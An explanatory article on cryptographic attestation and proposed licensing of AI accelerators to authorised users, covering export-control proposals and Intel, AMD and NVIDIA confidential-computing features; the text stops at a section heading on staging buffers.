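# Cryptographic attestation of authorised users for AI accelerators, and its basis in Intel and AMD confidential computing

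## What is hardware attestation, and how could it check users?

Hardware attestation lets a computer chip give a remote party signed evidence of what the chip is and which software it has loaded. Server processors from Intel and AMD support it, as do some AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. Cloud customers use it to check a rented machine before sending it anything confidential. Since 2023, officials and researchers have discussed using the same tools to make accelerators run only for parties and programs with a valid signed authorisation. An early outline of this idea is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

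Suppose a company rents a server with eight accelerators from a cloud provider to train a model. The provider, or an intruder in its network, could copy the company's training data. The company can address much of this risk by requesting an attestation report and withholding the data until it has verified the report. A government may have a different concern, that the company is a front for a buyer whom export law bars from having the accelerators. To enforce that law themselves, the accelerators would need some way to check the company and refuse its job.

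### The building blocks

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The common function SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash as a given file. A hash can therefore identify a piece of software. Engineers call the hash of loaded firmware or software its measurement.

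A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the message and the key. This check does not show who holds the private key, so it is often combined with a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device, party or program. Whether to trust a certificate depends on who signed it, so the signer's key usually has a certificate too, and the chain continues to a root key that the checking party accepted in advance. Web browsers check sites in this way. For chips, the root key normally belongs to the manufacturer.

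Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a device's hardware. An accelerator has its own firmware, separate from the server's operating system. Because firmware runs first and has wide powers, an attacker who replaces it can tamper with nearly everything that runs later. Secure boot guards against this by using code fixed in the chip to check the firmware's signature, and the device starts only if the firmware was signed with an accepted key. Such checks depend on the root of trust, a small part of the chip with its own secret key. No other component checks the root of trust, so outsiders have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances about it.

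A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a chip that protects code and data from the machine's operator and can attest to what it runs. Confidential computing means running workloads inside TEEs, so data stay protected while in use, not only on disk or in transit.

### How a chip proves what it is running

Chipmakers implement attestation in different ways, but *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides a common vocabulary. It describes the roles and messages without tying them to any processor design. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body responsible for most internet protocols, published it as RFC 9334, an informational document that sets no standard and defines no message formats. For the rented server, the procedure runs roughly as follows.

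1. In the factory, the chip receives a device key. Either equipment outside the chip generates the private key and copies it in, or the chip generates the key internally and never releases it. The manufacturer then signs a certificate over the matching public key. Both routes need guarding. A copied key can leak on the way, and even with an internal key an attacker might slip the manufacturer a public key of his own to sign.
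2. When the server powers up, it performs a measured boot. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel before starting that, and so on upwards. Each layer measures the next because a corrupted program could report a false hash for itself.
3. The verifier, which is the service that will check the report, sends a fresh random number, known as a nonce. Without it, the operator could record a good report on Monday and replay it on Tuesday after changing the firmware.
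4. The chip puts its measurements and the nonce into a report and signs the report, either with the device key or with another key that the device key has certified.
5. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificate chain to the manufacturer's root key and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with known-good values. The test can be strict equality, membership of an approved list, or a range, such as any firmware version above a certain number.
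7. The company decides. If the result satisfies it, it hands over the key that decrypts its data, a step known as key release. If not, it sends nothing.

Many systems combine the measurements from step 2 in one protected register *R*. For each new component with measurement *m*, the chip computes *R*(new) = *H*(*R*(old) ‖ *m*), where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value. The final value therefore depends on every component and the order they loaded in, so a malicious bootloader cannot hide that it ran by loading legitimate software afterwards.

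Measured boot records whatever loads on a device so that an outside party can judge it. Secure boot checks the firmware's signature during startup, and the device does not start if the signature is wrong. A chip with secure boot can therefore already reject firmware, but secure boot does not check who is using the chip.

The IETF document gives a name to every participant in this exchange.

| Role | Task | In the rented-server case |
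|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed report, or "evidence" | The server and its accelerators |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence | A checking service, which the chipmaker, the company or a third party may run |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The company, which releases or withholds its key |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's abilities | The manufacturer, through its certificate |
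| Reference value provider | Supplies known-good measurements | The manufacturer and the publishers of the software |
| Verifier owner | Sets the rules for judging evidence | Whoever administers the checking service |
| Relying party owner | Sets the rules for acting on results | The company's own administrators |

One organisation can fill several of these roles, as manufacturers often do. The evidence can also take different routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to the company. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the company, which forwards it to a verifier. The passport model has a practical advantage, because the server can reuse the result for as long as the company considers it recent enough.

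A server with eight accelerators is, strictly, a collection of attesters. The document's example of such a composite device is a large network router, in which one main module gathers evidence from all the others and sends a single report for the whole machine. If one of the server's accelerators contributes no evidence, the server's report cannot show what that accelerator is running.

### What a valid report leaves open

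A report that passes every check establishes that a genuine chip from a known manufacturer loaded certain software, but it does not identify the person using the machine. The chip signs the report with its own key, which works equally well for a lawful tenant, a thief or a smuggler's customer. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an enterprise that may want only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. For that it needs device-specific information, such as a list of the laptops' public keys. They conclude that a manufacturer's certificate helps to authenticate a device but is not necessarily enough to authorise it. CNAS accepts that on-chip mechanisms for AI chips would likewise need to be accompanied by a way to track who owns the chips.

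Attestation also does not show whether a chip is in Virginia or Shenzhen, and the chip's owner could falsify any location it reports. Timing the chip's response partly solves this. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that returns a signed answer to a trusted server within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of that server. A slow answer does not establish the chip's location, because network congestion can cause the same delay as distance.

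A program's purpose is even harder to check, because a hash identifies the program without describing it. A standard training program has the same hash whether its operator feeds it protein sequences to find a vaccine or a toxin, since the data usually lie outside the measured code. To prove which data set went into a training run, the user would have to make a separate claim with its own evidence. CNAS discusses this possibility as a matter for further development.

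The report can also be out of date as soon as the chip signs it, because the machine's state can change. The nonce establishes only when the report was signed, and the measurements in it may date from a boot several weeks earlier. If an attacker has since exploited a flaw in a running program, the recorded hash will still be that of the intact file. Verifiers can reduce the risk of relying on an outdated report by requesting reports more often, but they cannot eliminate it.

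### Which side has to prove itself

In ordinary attestation, the chip gives a user who does not trust the machine's operator evidence that the chip itself can be trusted. If the check fails, the user can withhold data, a decryption key or network access. This works as long as the operator wants something from whoever is checking. Someone who has bought smuggled accelerators and has his own data and code needs nothing from the checker, so his chips keep computing whether or not he sends an attestation report.

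Authorisation reverses the direction of attestation, so the user, here a company, proves its identity to the chip, which withholds computation until it does. The cryptographic tools can stay the same. An authorising body (a manufacturer, a regulator or several parties jointly) signs a certificate for the company's public key. The accelerator stores the authorising body's public key in its firmware or circuits. When a job arrives, the accelerator sends the company a random number, which the company signs with its private key and returns with the certificate. The accelerator verifies the certificate chain back to the stored key, checks the expiry date and whether its policy allows the company to use it, and then runs or refuses the job.

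In the IETF's vocabulary, the accelerator has become the relying party, and probably the verifier as well. More importantly, the relying party owner, who sets the rules, has changed. In the rented-server case, it is the customer, who wants to protect its own data. Under authorisation, it is the authorising body, and the firm that paid for the chip must follow that body's rules. Most of the dispute about these proposals is about this change, and very little is about the cryptography.

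The architecture allows such an arrangement, and two of its use cases come close to it. In the first, the operator of a power grid or chemical plant wants "only authorized code and users" to control dangerous equipment, so the equipment accepts commands only from requesters that satisfy its policy. The second is a watchdog timer against malware that blocks updates, which forces a restart unless it keeps receiving fresh evidence of the system's health. An operating licence, meaning a signed, expiring message without which a chip refuses to compute, would work much like the watchdog but require somebody's permission instead of evidence of health. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) takes this reversal much further, proposing thousands of small security blocks on one chip, each of which checks separately for a current authorisation.

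Attestation and authorisation are defeated in different ways. An attestation key must stay secret because whoever has it can forge evidence, and Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases even the device's owner must be unable to extract it. The authorising body's public key is not secret, so to get round authorisation the owner has to replace it with his own key or make the chip skip the comparison. Doing this by physical alteration unlocks one chip at a time, whereas a software flaw may unlock every chip of the same model. To enforce an expiry date, a chip also needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back. In many of today's TEEs, according to Birkholz and colleagues, the only available clock is outside the TEE, which therefore cannot rely on it.

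A working scheme would probably need the chip and the authorising body to prove themselves to each other. The body has good reason to ask for an attestation report before it issues a licence to a chip, since firmware that has been tampered with could ignore the licence. The IETF document allows for this kind of mutual attestation, but notes that one side has to go first, with information it can safely reveal to a party it hasn't yet verified.

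### Device, program, party and location

People discussing "authorised use" often conflate four things that could each be authenticated, and a check on any one of them can succeed while checks on the others fail.

For a device, the check compares its key with the manufacturer's certificate. How much this reveals depends on the design. Direct anonymous attestation shows that a chip belongs to a large set of genuine chips without showing which one it is, which many users would prefer for privacy. A licence for one particular chip instead needs a unique identity that the issuer can look up.

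Checking a program means checking its hash or its publisher's signature. CNAS cites the iPhone as an example, since Apple's on-chip mechanisms keep unauthorised applications off it. The check is the same whoever is using the phone.

Authenticating a party means checking that someone controls a private key which a certificate links to a name. A person or office issues that certificate after checking documents, and cryptography does not make their check more reliable. CNAS (2024), announcing a later working paper on the chip supply chain by Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, described shell companies as a way around existing export controls. A shell company that can deceive an exporter might well deceive a certificate issuer too. Authorised firms can also lend their keys or run jobs for unauthorised clients. The link between a key and a human being is usually indirect. In the login standard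 FIDO, for example, the user's phone or security key, not the website, checks the fingerprint or PIN, and attestation assures the website that the device is genuine.

US export law shows why a chip's location and its user need separate checks. A 2023 rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, extended the export licence requirement to chips bound for many otherwise unrestricted countries. It applied if the exporter knew that the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The agency's reason was that such companies could set up servers abroad and continue training models there. An accelerator in Frankfurt could therefore pass a location check even if a prohibited party controlled it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible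 AI Development* (2025) treats location verification and offline licensing as separate mechanisms.

### Where the proposal came from

In the same export rule, published on 25 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security also asked the public for technical ways to stop controlled chips from working together in numbers large enough to train big AI models with dangerous capabilities. Chips with such a limit could then be exempted from the controls. In the agency's example, a group of up to 256 accelerators could exchange data freely among themselves but could communicate with the outside at no more than one gigabyte per second in at least one direction. The devices would identify one another by cryptographic signatures, with the private keys stored in a tamperproof root of trust on each device. The agency asked for proposals that would be hard to circumvent, with estimates of cost, timing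 and demand.

In that example, devices authenticate themselves to other devices. This caps the size of the cluster but does not check who the user is, so anyone who obtained such a product could use it for any job that fitted. In a nearby question, the agency asked cloud providers how they would identify a customer developing a powerful model, and whether they could feasibly comply with further rules.

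RAND, an American research organisation, addressed the technical question in a January 2024 working paper by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues. The paper's subtitle repeats the agency's phrase about technical solutions to exempt items under export classifications 3A090 and 4A090. The paper discusses two mechanisms that could limit the uses of US-designed chips, according to the copy of RAND's summary in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*.

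The CNAS report, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, appeared in the same month, and CNAS (2024) announced it as a collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The report argues for controls on the chip itself because smugglers were already getting AI chips past export controls, and export controls broad enough to catch them would hurt American chip firms and alienate partner countries. If chips could block or limit unauthorised users, the government could aim its rules at particular users and uses. The report separates "verification", in which a user proves claims about the chip's work to another party, from operating licences, which let the authorities act when an owner obtained a chip unlawfully or refuses a legally required verification. A licence reverses the usual direction of proof, because the chip checks whether its user is authorised.

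CNAS also argued that much of the required technology was already on the market. Google remotely checks the chips in its data centres for signs of compromise, and many multiplayer games rely on a Trusted Platform Module, a security component in personal computers, to prevent cheating. These examples support the claim that the functions exist, but they are weaker evidence that the functions would withstand a determined owner. CNAS acknowledged that commercial versions are not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

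OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, suggested similar hardware for a different reason. Its *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (3 May 2024) proposed six security measures, beginning with trusted computing for AI accelerators. GPUs would attest to their authenticity and integrity. Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, would stay encrypted until they reached the GPU. Each GPU would also have a unique cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt its weights for specific GPUs or groups of GPUs, and only those belonging to authorised parties could decrypt them.

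OpenAI's wording resembles the export-control proposals, but its aim is to protect a model, not to restrict computing power. The owner of the weights controls access by withholding a key, as the company with the rented server does. A GPU outside the authorised group would still run any other program for anybody. Nothing in OpenAI's text supports the idea that a chip should refuse to work for an unlicensed owner, though the unique identities it asks for would be useful to anyone who wanted to build such a chip.

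OpenAI said at the time that confidential computing on GPUs was at an early stage, and warned that the CPU version had had vulnerabilities. The technology has since spread. VentureBeat describes NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES trade show in 2026, as the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple, Google and Meta as companies that already answer users' AI requests inside such protected environments, and points out that those users still have to trust the hardware maker.

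## What can Intel and AMD processors already attest and restrict?

Besides its eight accelerators, the rented server has ordinary processors from Intel or AMD, which supported confidential computing before accelerators did. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a program. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cloud providers run many virtual machines on one server, and a program called the hypervisor creates them and divides the hardware among them. Each virtual machine is called a guest, and the customer who supplies its software is called the guest owner.

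All three technologies produce signed reports that a remote party can check. Intel and AMD have also sold processors that block unapproved programs or altered firmware from starting, or that keep a function switched off until someone pays for it. These restrictions are the closest precedents for a chip that checks whether its user is authorised, and their commercial history is mixed.

### SGX: protecting part of a program

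An operating system can normally read the memory of every program it runs, so whoever controls the system can copy a program's secrets. With Intel SGX, a developer moves the sensitive part of a program, such as the code that handles decryption keys, into an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks all other code on the machine, including the firmware and the kernel, from accessing it, according to the Fedora Project's *Intel SGX Software Stack*, a 2025 proposal for a Linux distribution.

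The processor hashes the enclave's code and initial data while loading them. The developer has already signed the expected hash, and the processor won't start an enclave whose contents produce a different one. The processor also records a hash of the developer's public key. A remote party can therefore require one exact build, or accept any build signed by a developer it trusts.

To produce a report that outsiders can check, the enclave passes its measurements to an Intel-supplied quoting enclave, which signs them. Intel calls the result a quote. Intel's older signing scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID, was a form of direct anonymous attestation. Intel has since removed it from its Linux software and kept a scheme based on ordinary elliptic-curve signatures.

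SGX is demanding to program for because developers have to decide which parts of a program belong inside the enclave. Intel deprecated it in its 11th-generation processors but had no plans to do so in its Xeon Scalable server chips, according to a support page it last reviewed in January 2022. On servers, TDX now relies on SGX for signing, which is the main reason the Fedora proposal gives for packaging the software. Intel expects to release its last SGX and TDX attestation software for Windows in the second half of 2026, while the Linux version continues.

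### TDX: protecting a virtual machine on Intel processors

TDX protects a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain. The customer's operating system and programs run inside it unmodified. The processor encrypts the memory of each trust domain with a separate key, so the hypervisor can schedule the domain but cannot read its contents.

The hypervisor still creates the trust domain, so a dishonest provider could load altered software at that point. To expose this, Intel software called the TDX module measures the domain during its creation. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how those measurements become a report that a customer can check.

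1. The trust domain asks the TDX module for a report and supplies any data it wants to include, such as the verifier's nonce.
2. The processor computes a message authentication code, which is a checksum made with a secret key, over that data and the measurements of the trust domain and the TDX module.
3. The hypervisor carries the report to the quoting enclave. Because the provider controls the hypervisor, the quoting enclave first checks the code to make sure that nothing changed on the way.
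4. The quoting enclave turns the report into a signed quote.

The second step alone would not help a remote customer, because checking the code requires the processor's secret. Anyone with the right public key can check the quote. Chantasantitam and colleagues identify the signing key as a provisioning certification key. Intel certifies this key, so the customer's chain of trust ends at Intel.

The customer has to trust Intel's processor, the TDX module and the quoting enclave, but not the cloud provider. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that Intel has implemented the processor and the module correctly, and they leave denial of service outside their threat model. The provider can always stop a trust domain or switch off the server, so TDX does not guarantee that a job will run, only that the customer's data stay secret.

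### SEV-SNP: protecting a virtual machine on AMD processors

AMD outlined SEV-SNP in January 2020, and Linux gained support for it in June 2022. In August 2023 AMD published the source code of the firmware for Genoa, a generation of its server processors (*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP*, 2024). Outsiders can therefore read the code that assembles the attestation reports. This code runs on the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor inside the main chip.

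Each guest has its own encryption key. When a guest reads or writes memory, the memory controller selects the key using the guest's identification number. Data is encrypted when it leaves the processor for the memory chips, but stays unencrypted in the processor's caches. Encryption alone would still let a hypervisor move encrypted pages or put back old ones, so AMD added the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each page of physical memory. A page cannot belong to two guests at once or appear twice in the same guest. According to Dasharo's *AMD platform security features*, documentation for an alternative server firmware, the table stops a hypervisor from remapping, replaying or corrupting guest memory.

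AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes the launch in three commands. The first starts a new measurement. The hypervisor uses the second to insert pages into the guest's memory, and the firmware extends the measurement with each insertion. The third fixes the measurement's final value. One of the inserted pages can hold secret keys that the guest uses to exchange encrypted, numbered messages with the firmware. The hypervisor delivers these messages but cannot read them, or alter or replay them without detection.

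The guest can then request a report at any time and add 512 bits of its own data. For example, it can generate a key pair and include a hash of the public key. A customer who accepts the report can encrypt training data with that key, knowing that the matching private key belongs to the guest described in the report. The report also contains the 384-bit launch measurement, the firmware versions and, unless the operator hides it, an identifier unique to the chip.

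A provider can now request a report about a guest without involving the guest. This might interest a regulator, because the report could show an inspector which virtual machine image a tenant is running even if the tenant doesn't cooperate. However, the firmware fills the 512-bit field in such a report with zeros, so the inspector cannot put a nonce there to rule out the reuse of an old report. The image's hash would not identify the tenant either.

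#### AMD's report keys

The firmware normally signs with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). It derives this key from secrets unique to the chip and from the security version numbers of the bootloader, the firmware and the processor's microcode. A chip can compute the VCEK for its current version or an older one, but not for a newer one. A customer can therefore reject chips with older firmware by accepting only signatures made with the key for a patched version.

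According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), the AMD Root Key certifies the AMD SEV Key, which certifies the VCEK. Each processor generation generally has its own root key, with a certificate valid for 25 years. AMD generates certificates for individual chips on request instead of storing them. These are valid for seven years, and AMD publishes a list of revoked certificates. AMD could make it progressively harder to prove that a particular chip is genuine by refusing requests for its certificate, but the chip would still run.

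Cloud providers can use another key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD derives it from a secret seed that it keeps for each enrolled provider, and the provider loads the key into its machines. A report signed with a VLEK therefore reveals which provider obtained the key from AMD, as well as information about the device, but nothing about that provider's customers.

The operator can withhold attestation evidence but cannot forge it. A hypervisor can set a flag that makes the firmware write zeros in place of the signature. It can also report an older firmware version than the one installed, so that customers have time to fetch new certificates, but it cannot report a newer one.

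The two virtual-machine technologies compare as follows.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated unit | A virtual machine, or "trust domain" | A virtual machine, or "guest" |
| Memory encryption | Separate key for each trust domain | Separate key for each guest |
| What measures the virtual machine | The TDX module, during creation | Firmware on the AMD Secure Processor, during launch |
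| What signs the report | Intel's quoting enclave, after checking the processor's authentication code | The same firmware, directly |
| Report key | A provisioning certification key | The chip's VCEK or the provider's VLEK |
| Where the chain ends | Intel | AMD, for the VCEK by way of the AMD SEV Key and the AMD Root Key |

### Intel's approval of SGX enclaves

Starting an SGX enclave originally required both the developer's signature and a second permission. A feature called launch control enforced this second permission, which at first came from Intel. According to Intel's developer manual, a special Launch Enclave has to issue a token for an ordinary enclave before the processor initialises it. The token identifies the enclave and its signer and includes an authentication code that the processor can check.

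To recognise a genuine Launch Enclave, the processor hashes the public key that signed it and compares the result with a 256-bit value in its own registers. By default, this value was the hash of an Intel key. Intel's standard Launch Enclave issued tokens under Intel's policy, which used a list of approved signers. A software company therefore needed Intel's consent to ship a production enclave, even for machines that its customers owned.

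An authorisation scheme for accelerators would work much like launch control, in that a body signs permissions and the chip checks them against a key it already holds. Launch control checked software publishers but not the person using the computer. A refusal also had limited effect, because the publisher could run the same code outside an enclave, without the protection.

Linux developers objected to Intel's role and declined to support processors that accepted only Intel's key. Intel responded with Flexible Launch Control, which makes the registers writable. The Linux code change *x86/{cpufeatures,msr}: Add Intel SGX Launch Control hardware bits* distinguishes a rigid mode, in which Intel, the firmware or another outside party makes the final decision, from a flexible mode, in which the kernel does. The machine's settings determine which mode applies. Christopherson (2020) noted in an earlier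 version of the change that the platform must provide a Launch Enclave if the registers are read-only.

An owner could in principle use the flexible mode to impose stricter rules than Intel's. A 2019 message to the Linux kernel mailing list proposed a file of approved signing keys, which the administrator could lock against changes until the next restart. If the owner did nothing, the driver would start any enclave.

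Intel has now dropped its own approval system on Linux. Version 2.28.100.1 of its SGX platform software, the release after version 2.27.100.1 of 19 December 2025 (Intel, 2025), no longer includes the Launch Enclave or the files that listed approved signers. Intel recommends Flexible Launch Control through the driver built into Linux, and programs that still request a launch token through its developer kit receive an error. The processor still performs the key comparison, but on an ordinary Linux server the owner's kernel now decides what the comparison will accept.

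### AMD's identity block

SEV-SNP allows a customer to sign a permission for its own virtual machine. The customer signs an identity block containing the expected launch measurement, identifying information and the virtual machine's policy. The hypervisor submits the block with the last launch command. Before the virtual machine can run, the firmware compares the expected measurement with the one it has computed, compares the policy in the block with the one set at launch, and checks the signature.

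The customer's policy restricts what the provider can do with the guest, and a chip in the provider's own server enforces it. The policy can forbid debugging, confine the guest to one processor socket or require a minimum version of the firmware interface. AMD specifies that nobody can change the policy during the guest's lifetime, and if the guest moves to another server, the firmware there enforces the same policy.

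AMD made the identity block optional, so the provider can leave it out. The customer would notice, because attestation reports include hashes of the keys that signed the block. If the hash of its own key is missing, the customer can withhold its data.

Any customer can generate a signing key for an identity block. The firmware checks that the signature is mathematically valid but not that the signer is on an approved list, so whoever reads the attestation report must decide whether to trust the key. SGX launch control did check signers against an approved list. To turn the identity block into an authorisation check, AMD would have to make it compulsory and have the firmware compare the signer's key with one that an authorising body had chosen in advance. The check would still cover only the virtual machine's starting contents, so a tenant who passed it could log in afterwards and load a different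 program. AMD's January 2025 specification keeps the identity block as an optional part of the firmware interface.

### AMD Platform Secure Boot

In 2018 ServeTheHome, a website that reviews servers, put an AMD EPYC 7251 processor into a Dell server for a test. Afterwards the processor would not work in the site's other machines because it had become permanently tied to Dell's firmware.

The cause was Platform Secure Boot, which AMD described to the site in 2020 as a defence against malware that hides in a server's firmware. Processors leave the factory unlocked. When a processor first starts on a motherboard with the feature enabled, it burns fuses that bind it to the server maker's firmware-signing key. From then on, it works only with motherboards that use the same key. The fuses cannot be reset, so neither the owner nor a later buyer can undo the binding.

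The security consultancy IOActive (2024) examined the register that shows the state of these fuses. The register has fields for the vendor and model, a setting that rejects firmware signed with AMD's own root key, and a lock that makes the configuration permanent. Other fields let a vendor revoke old signing keys and prevent a return to older firmware. Readers commenting on ServeTheHome's article worried that a leaked vendor key would expose every processor locked to that vendor. These fields partly address that concern, but revocation would help only on machines that had received the update.

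Lenovo, like Dell, locks EPYC and Threadripper Pro processors, according to ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs*. HPE first told the site that it used the feature, then corrected itself and said it stores its key in a separate management chip and leaves the processors unlocked. ServeTheHome worried mainly that second-hand buyers might discover too late that a processor works only in one brand of server. Several readers called the feature vendor lock-in, but others who described themselves as large buyers said it was a reason to choose AMD.

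Platform Secure Boot has the most drastic effect of the restrictions in this section, because a processor that rejects the firmware does not start at all. However, it does not check who owns the server. A smuggler who buys a complete Dell machine gets a matching processor and motherboard, so the machine will boot for him as it would for a legitimate buyer.

### Intel On Demand

Intel On Demand kept some functions of a processor switched off until the customer bought a licence, although the circuits were already in the chip. Intel presented the idea in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon, according to TechSpot, and brought it to its fourth-generation Xeon Scalable server processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* lists SGX among the functions on sale, along with units for compressing, moving and analysing data. Customers could pay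 once for permanent activation or pay according to use.

The processor's owner could not legitimately switch on the functions without buying a licence issued by Intel. Once a licence unlocked a function, the owner chose which software and users could use it.

The scheme appears to have ended. Intel archived the public repository for the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documentation from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that On Demand is absent from the newer Xeon 6 processors. Both articles rely on reporting by the Linux news site Phoronix and cite no announcement from Intel, so the evidence for a formal cancellation is indirect. Customers had complained about paying extra for circuits they had already bought. Intel had tried a similar scheme around 2010, when it sold activation codes that unlocked extra cache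 memory and a performance feature on one inexpensive Pentium model. TechRadar describes a hostile reception and a quick withdrawal.

The locks failed commercially, but not necessarily technically. The complaints were about price and ownership. A compulsory licence for AI accelerators would probably attract similar objections, and buyers could not decline it as they could an optional feature.

### How far these permissions reach

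The four features give control to different parties.

| Feature | Who controls the permission | Who is restricted | Can the machine's owner avoid it? | Commercial outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX launch control | Intel at first, later the platform owner | Publishers of enclaves | Yes in flexible mode, no in rigid mode | Intel has withdrawn its approval software on Linux |
| AMD identity block | The guest owner | The cloud provider | Yes, by omitting it, but the customer can tell | Remains an optional part of SEV-SNP |
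| AMD Platform Secure Boot | The server maker | Anyone who installs other firmware or moves the processor | Not after the fuses have burned | Dell and Lenovo use it, HPE does not |
| Intel On Demand | Intel | The processor's owner | Only by doing without the feature | Apparently discontinued |

Processors have enforced permissions set by outside parties for years, sometimes against the buyer's wishes. But none of the four features checks who submitted a job. A launch token names a program and its publisher, an identity block fixes a virtual machine's starting contents, Platform Secure Boot checks the firmware, and an On Demand licence applies to the processor's own functions. An intruder using an authorised researcher's account would pass all of these checks, just as the researcher would.

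The features also run on the server's main processor, while the accelerators do most of the arithmetic for a large AI model. Blocking an enclave or a protected virtual machine would not by itself stop an ordinary, unprotected program from using the accelerators. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* accordingly discusses AI chips that compute only with a licence as something manufacturers could design in future.

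## How far has confidential computing reached AI accelerators?

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine from the server's operator, but only while its data stay in the processor and the memory attached to it. In the rented server, the company's training data and model weights have to travel to the eight accelerators over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices. The operator controls this connection and could record or alter whatever passes over it.

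Software solves the same problem for disks and network cards by encrypting data before it leaves the virtual machine. This works for a disk because it can store encrypted data without reading it. But a GPU has to hold data in readable form to compute on it, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) points out. The protection therefore has to extend to the GPU, and the customer needs evidence about the GPU as well as the processor.

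NVIDIA introduced the first commercial version of confidential computing for AI accelerators in its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. Academic designs came earlier. Graviton, from 2018, changed how a GPU handles commands, but it could be tested only in emulation because NVIDIA's hardware was closed.

### One job on a confidential GPU

NVIDIA describes its design only in outline and keeps most of the firmware secret. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed the design by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls from the closed-source ones and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. They tested a single H100 attached to a virtual machine under SEV-SNP. A job on such a system runs roughly as follows.

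1. The GPU starts a series of small security processors. The driver in the virtual machine supplies part of their firmware, and the GPU runs it only if NVIDIA has signed it.
2. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for each kind of traffic and each direction. An H100 uses 44 of these keys.
3. A firewall in the GPU shuts the server's operator out of most control registers and out of the protected region of GPU memory.
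4. A verifier in the virtual machine requests the GPU's certificates and attestation report and checks them.
5. If the checks succeed, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, and the owner of the model or data can release the decryption key.
6. The virtual machine encrypts each piece of data for the GPU and places it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it inside its protected region.
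7. The GPU computes, encrypts the results and returns them through a staging buffer. When the driver frees GPU memory, a security processor overwrites it.

NVIDIA has authenticated the firmware on its data-centre GPUs since the V100, three generations before Hopper. Confidential computing added the attestation report, the encrypted session and the firewall, which together let a remote customer check the GPU and use it privately.

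Confidential mode is optional. The GPU stores the setting in a small memory chip and applies it at the next reset. With the mode off, the same hardware runs ordinary jobs without any of these steps.

#### GPU attestation

NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacturing. At start-up, the GPU derives a second key from a secret stored in its fuses and measurements of its firmware, and uses this key to sign attestation reports. Different firmware would therefore produce a different signing key.

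The report's certificate chain has five certificates and ends at NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also uses an NVIDIA online service to check whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. The report contains 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with signed reference values downloaded from another NVIDIA service.

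NVIDIA thus vouches for the device, publishes the values a healthy device should report and keeps the revocation list. If NVIDIA revoked a GPU's certificate, the GPU would fail attestation but would still run, as an AMD processor does without a certificate.

A GPU report is not enough by itself, because the virtual machine holds the data before the transfer and has full control over the GPU's settings. An attacker inside the virtual machine could take all of it without touching the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company's Remote Attestation Service therefore checks the GPU's report together with the TDX or SEV-SNP measurements. The check normally happens once, at start-up, rather than at each request to the model.

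Key release can then depend on the whole machine. In NVIDIA's reference design for containers, which are packaged applications, the model stays encrypted until a key broker has accepted the attestation evidence. This protects a model even on a customer's own premises, and NVIDIA names Dell and SpaceXAI as companies that use it there on Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper. In that setting the model is being protected from the machine's owner, but as in OpenAI's 2024 proposal, withholding the key denies the owner only that one model.

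#### Staging buffers and GPU memory

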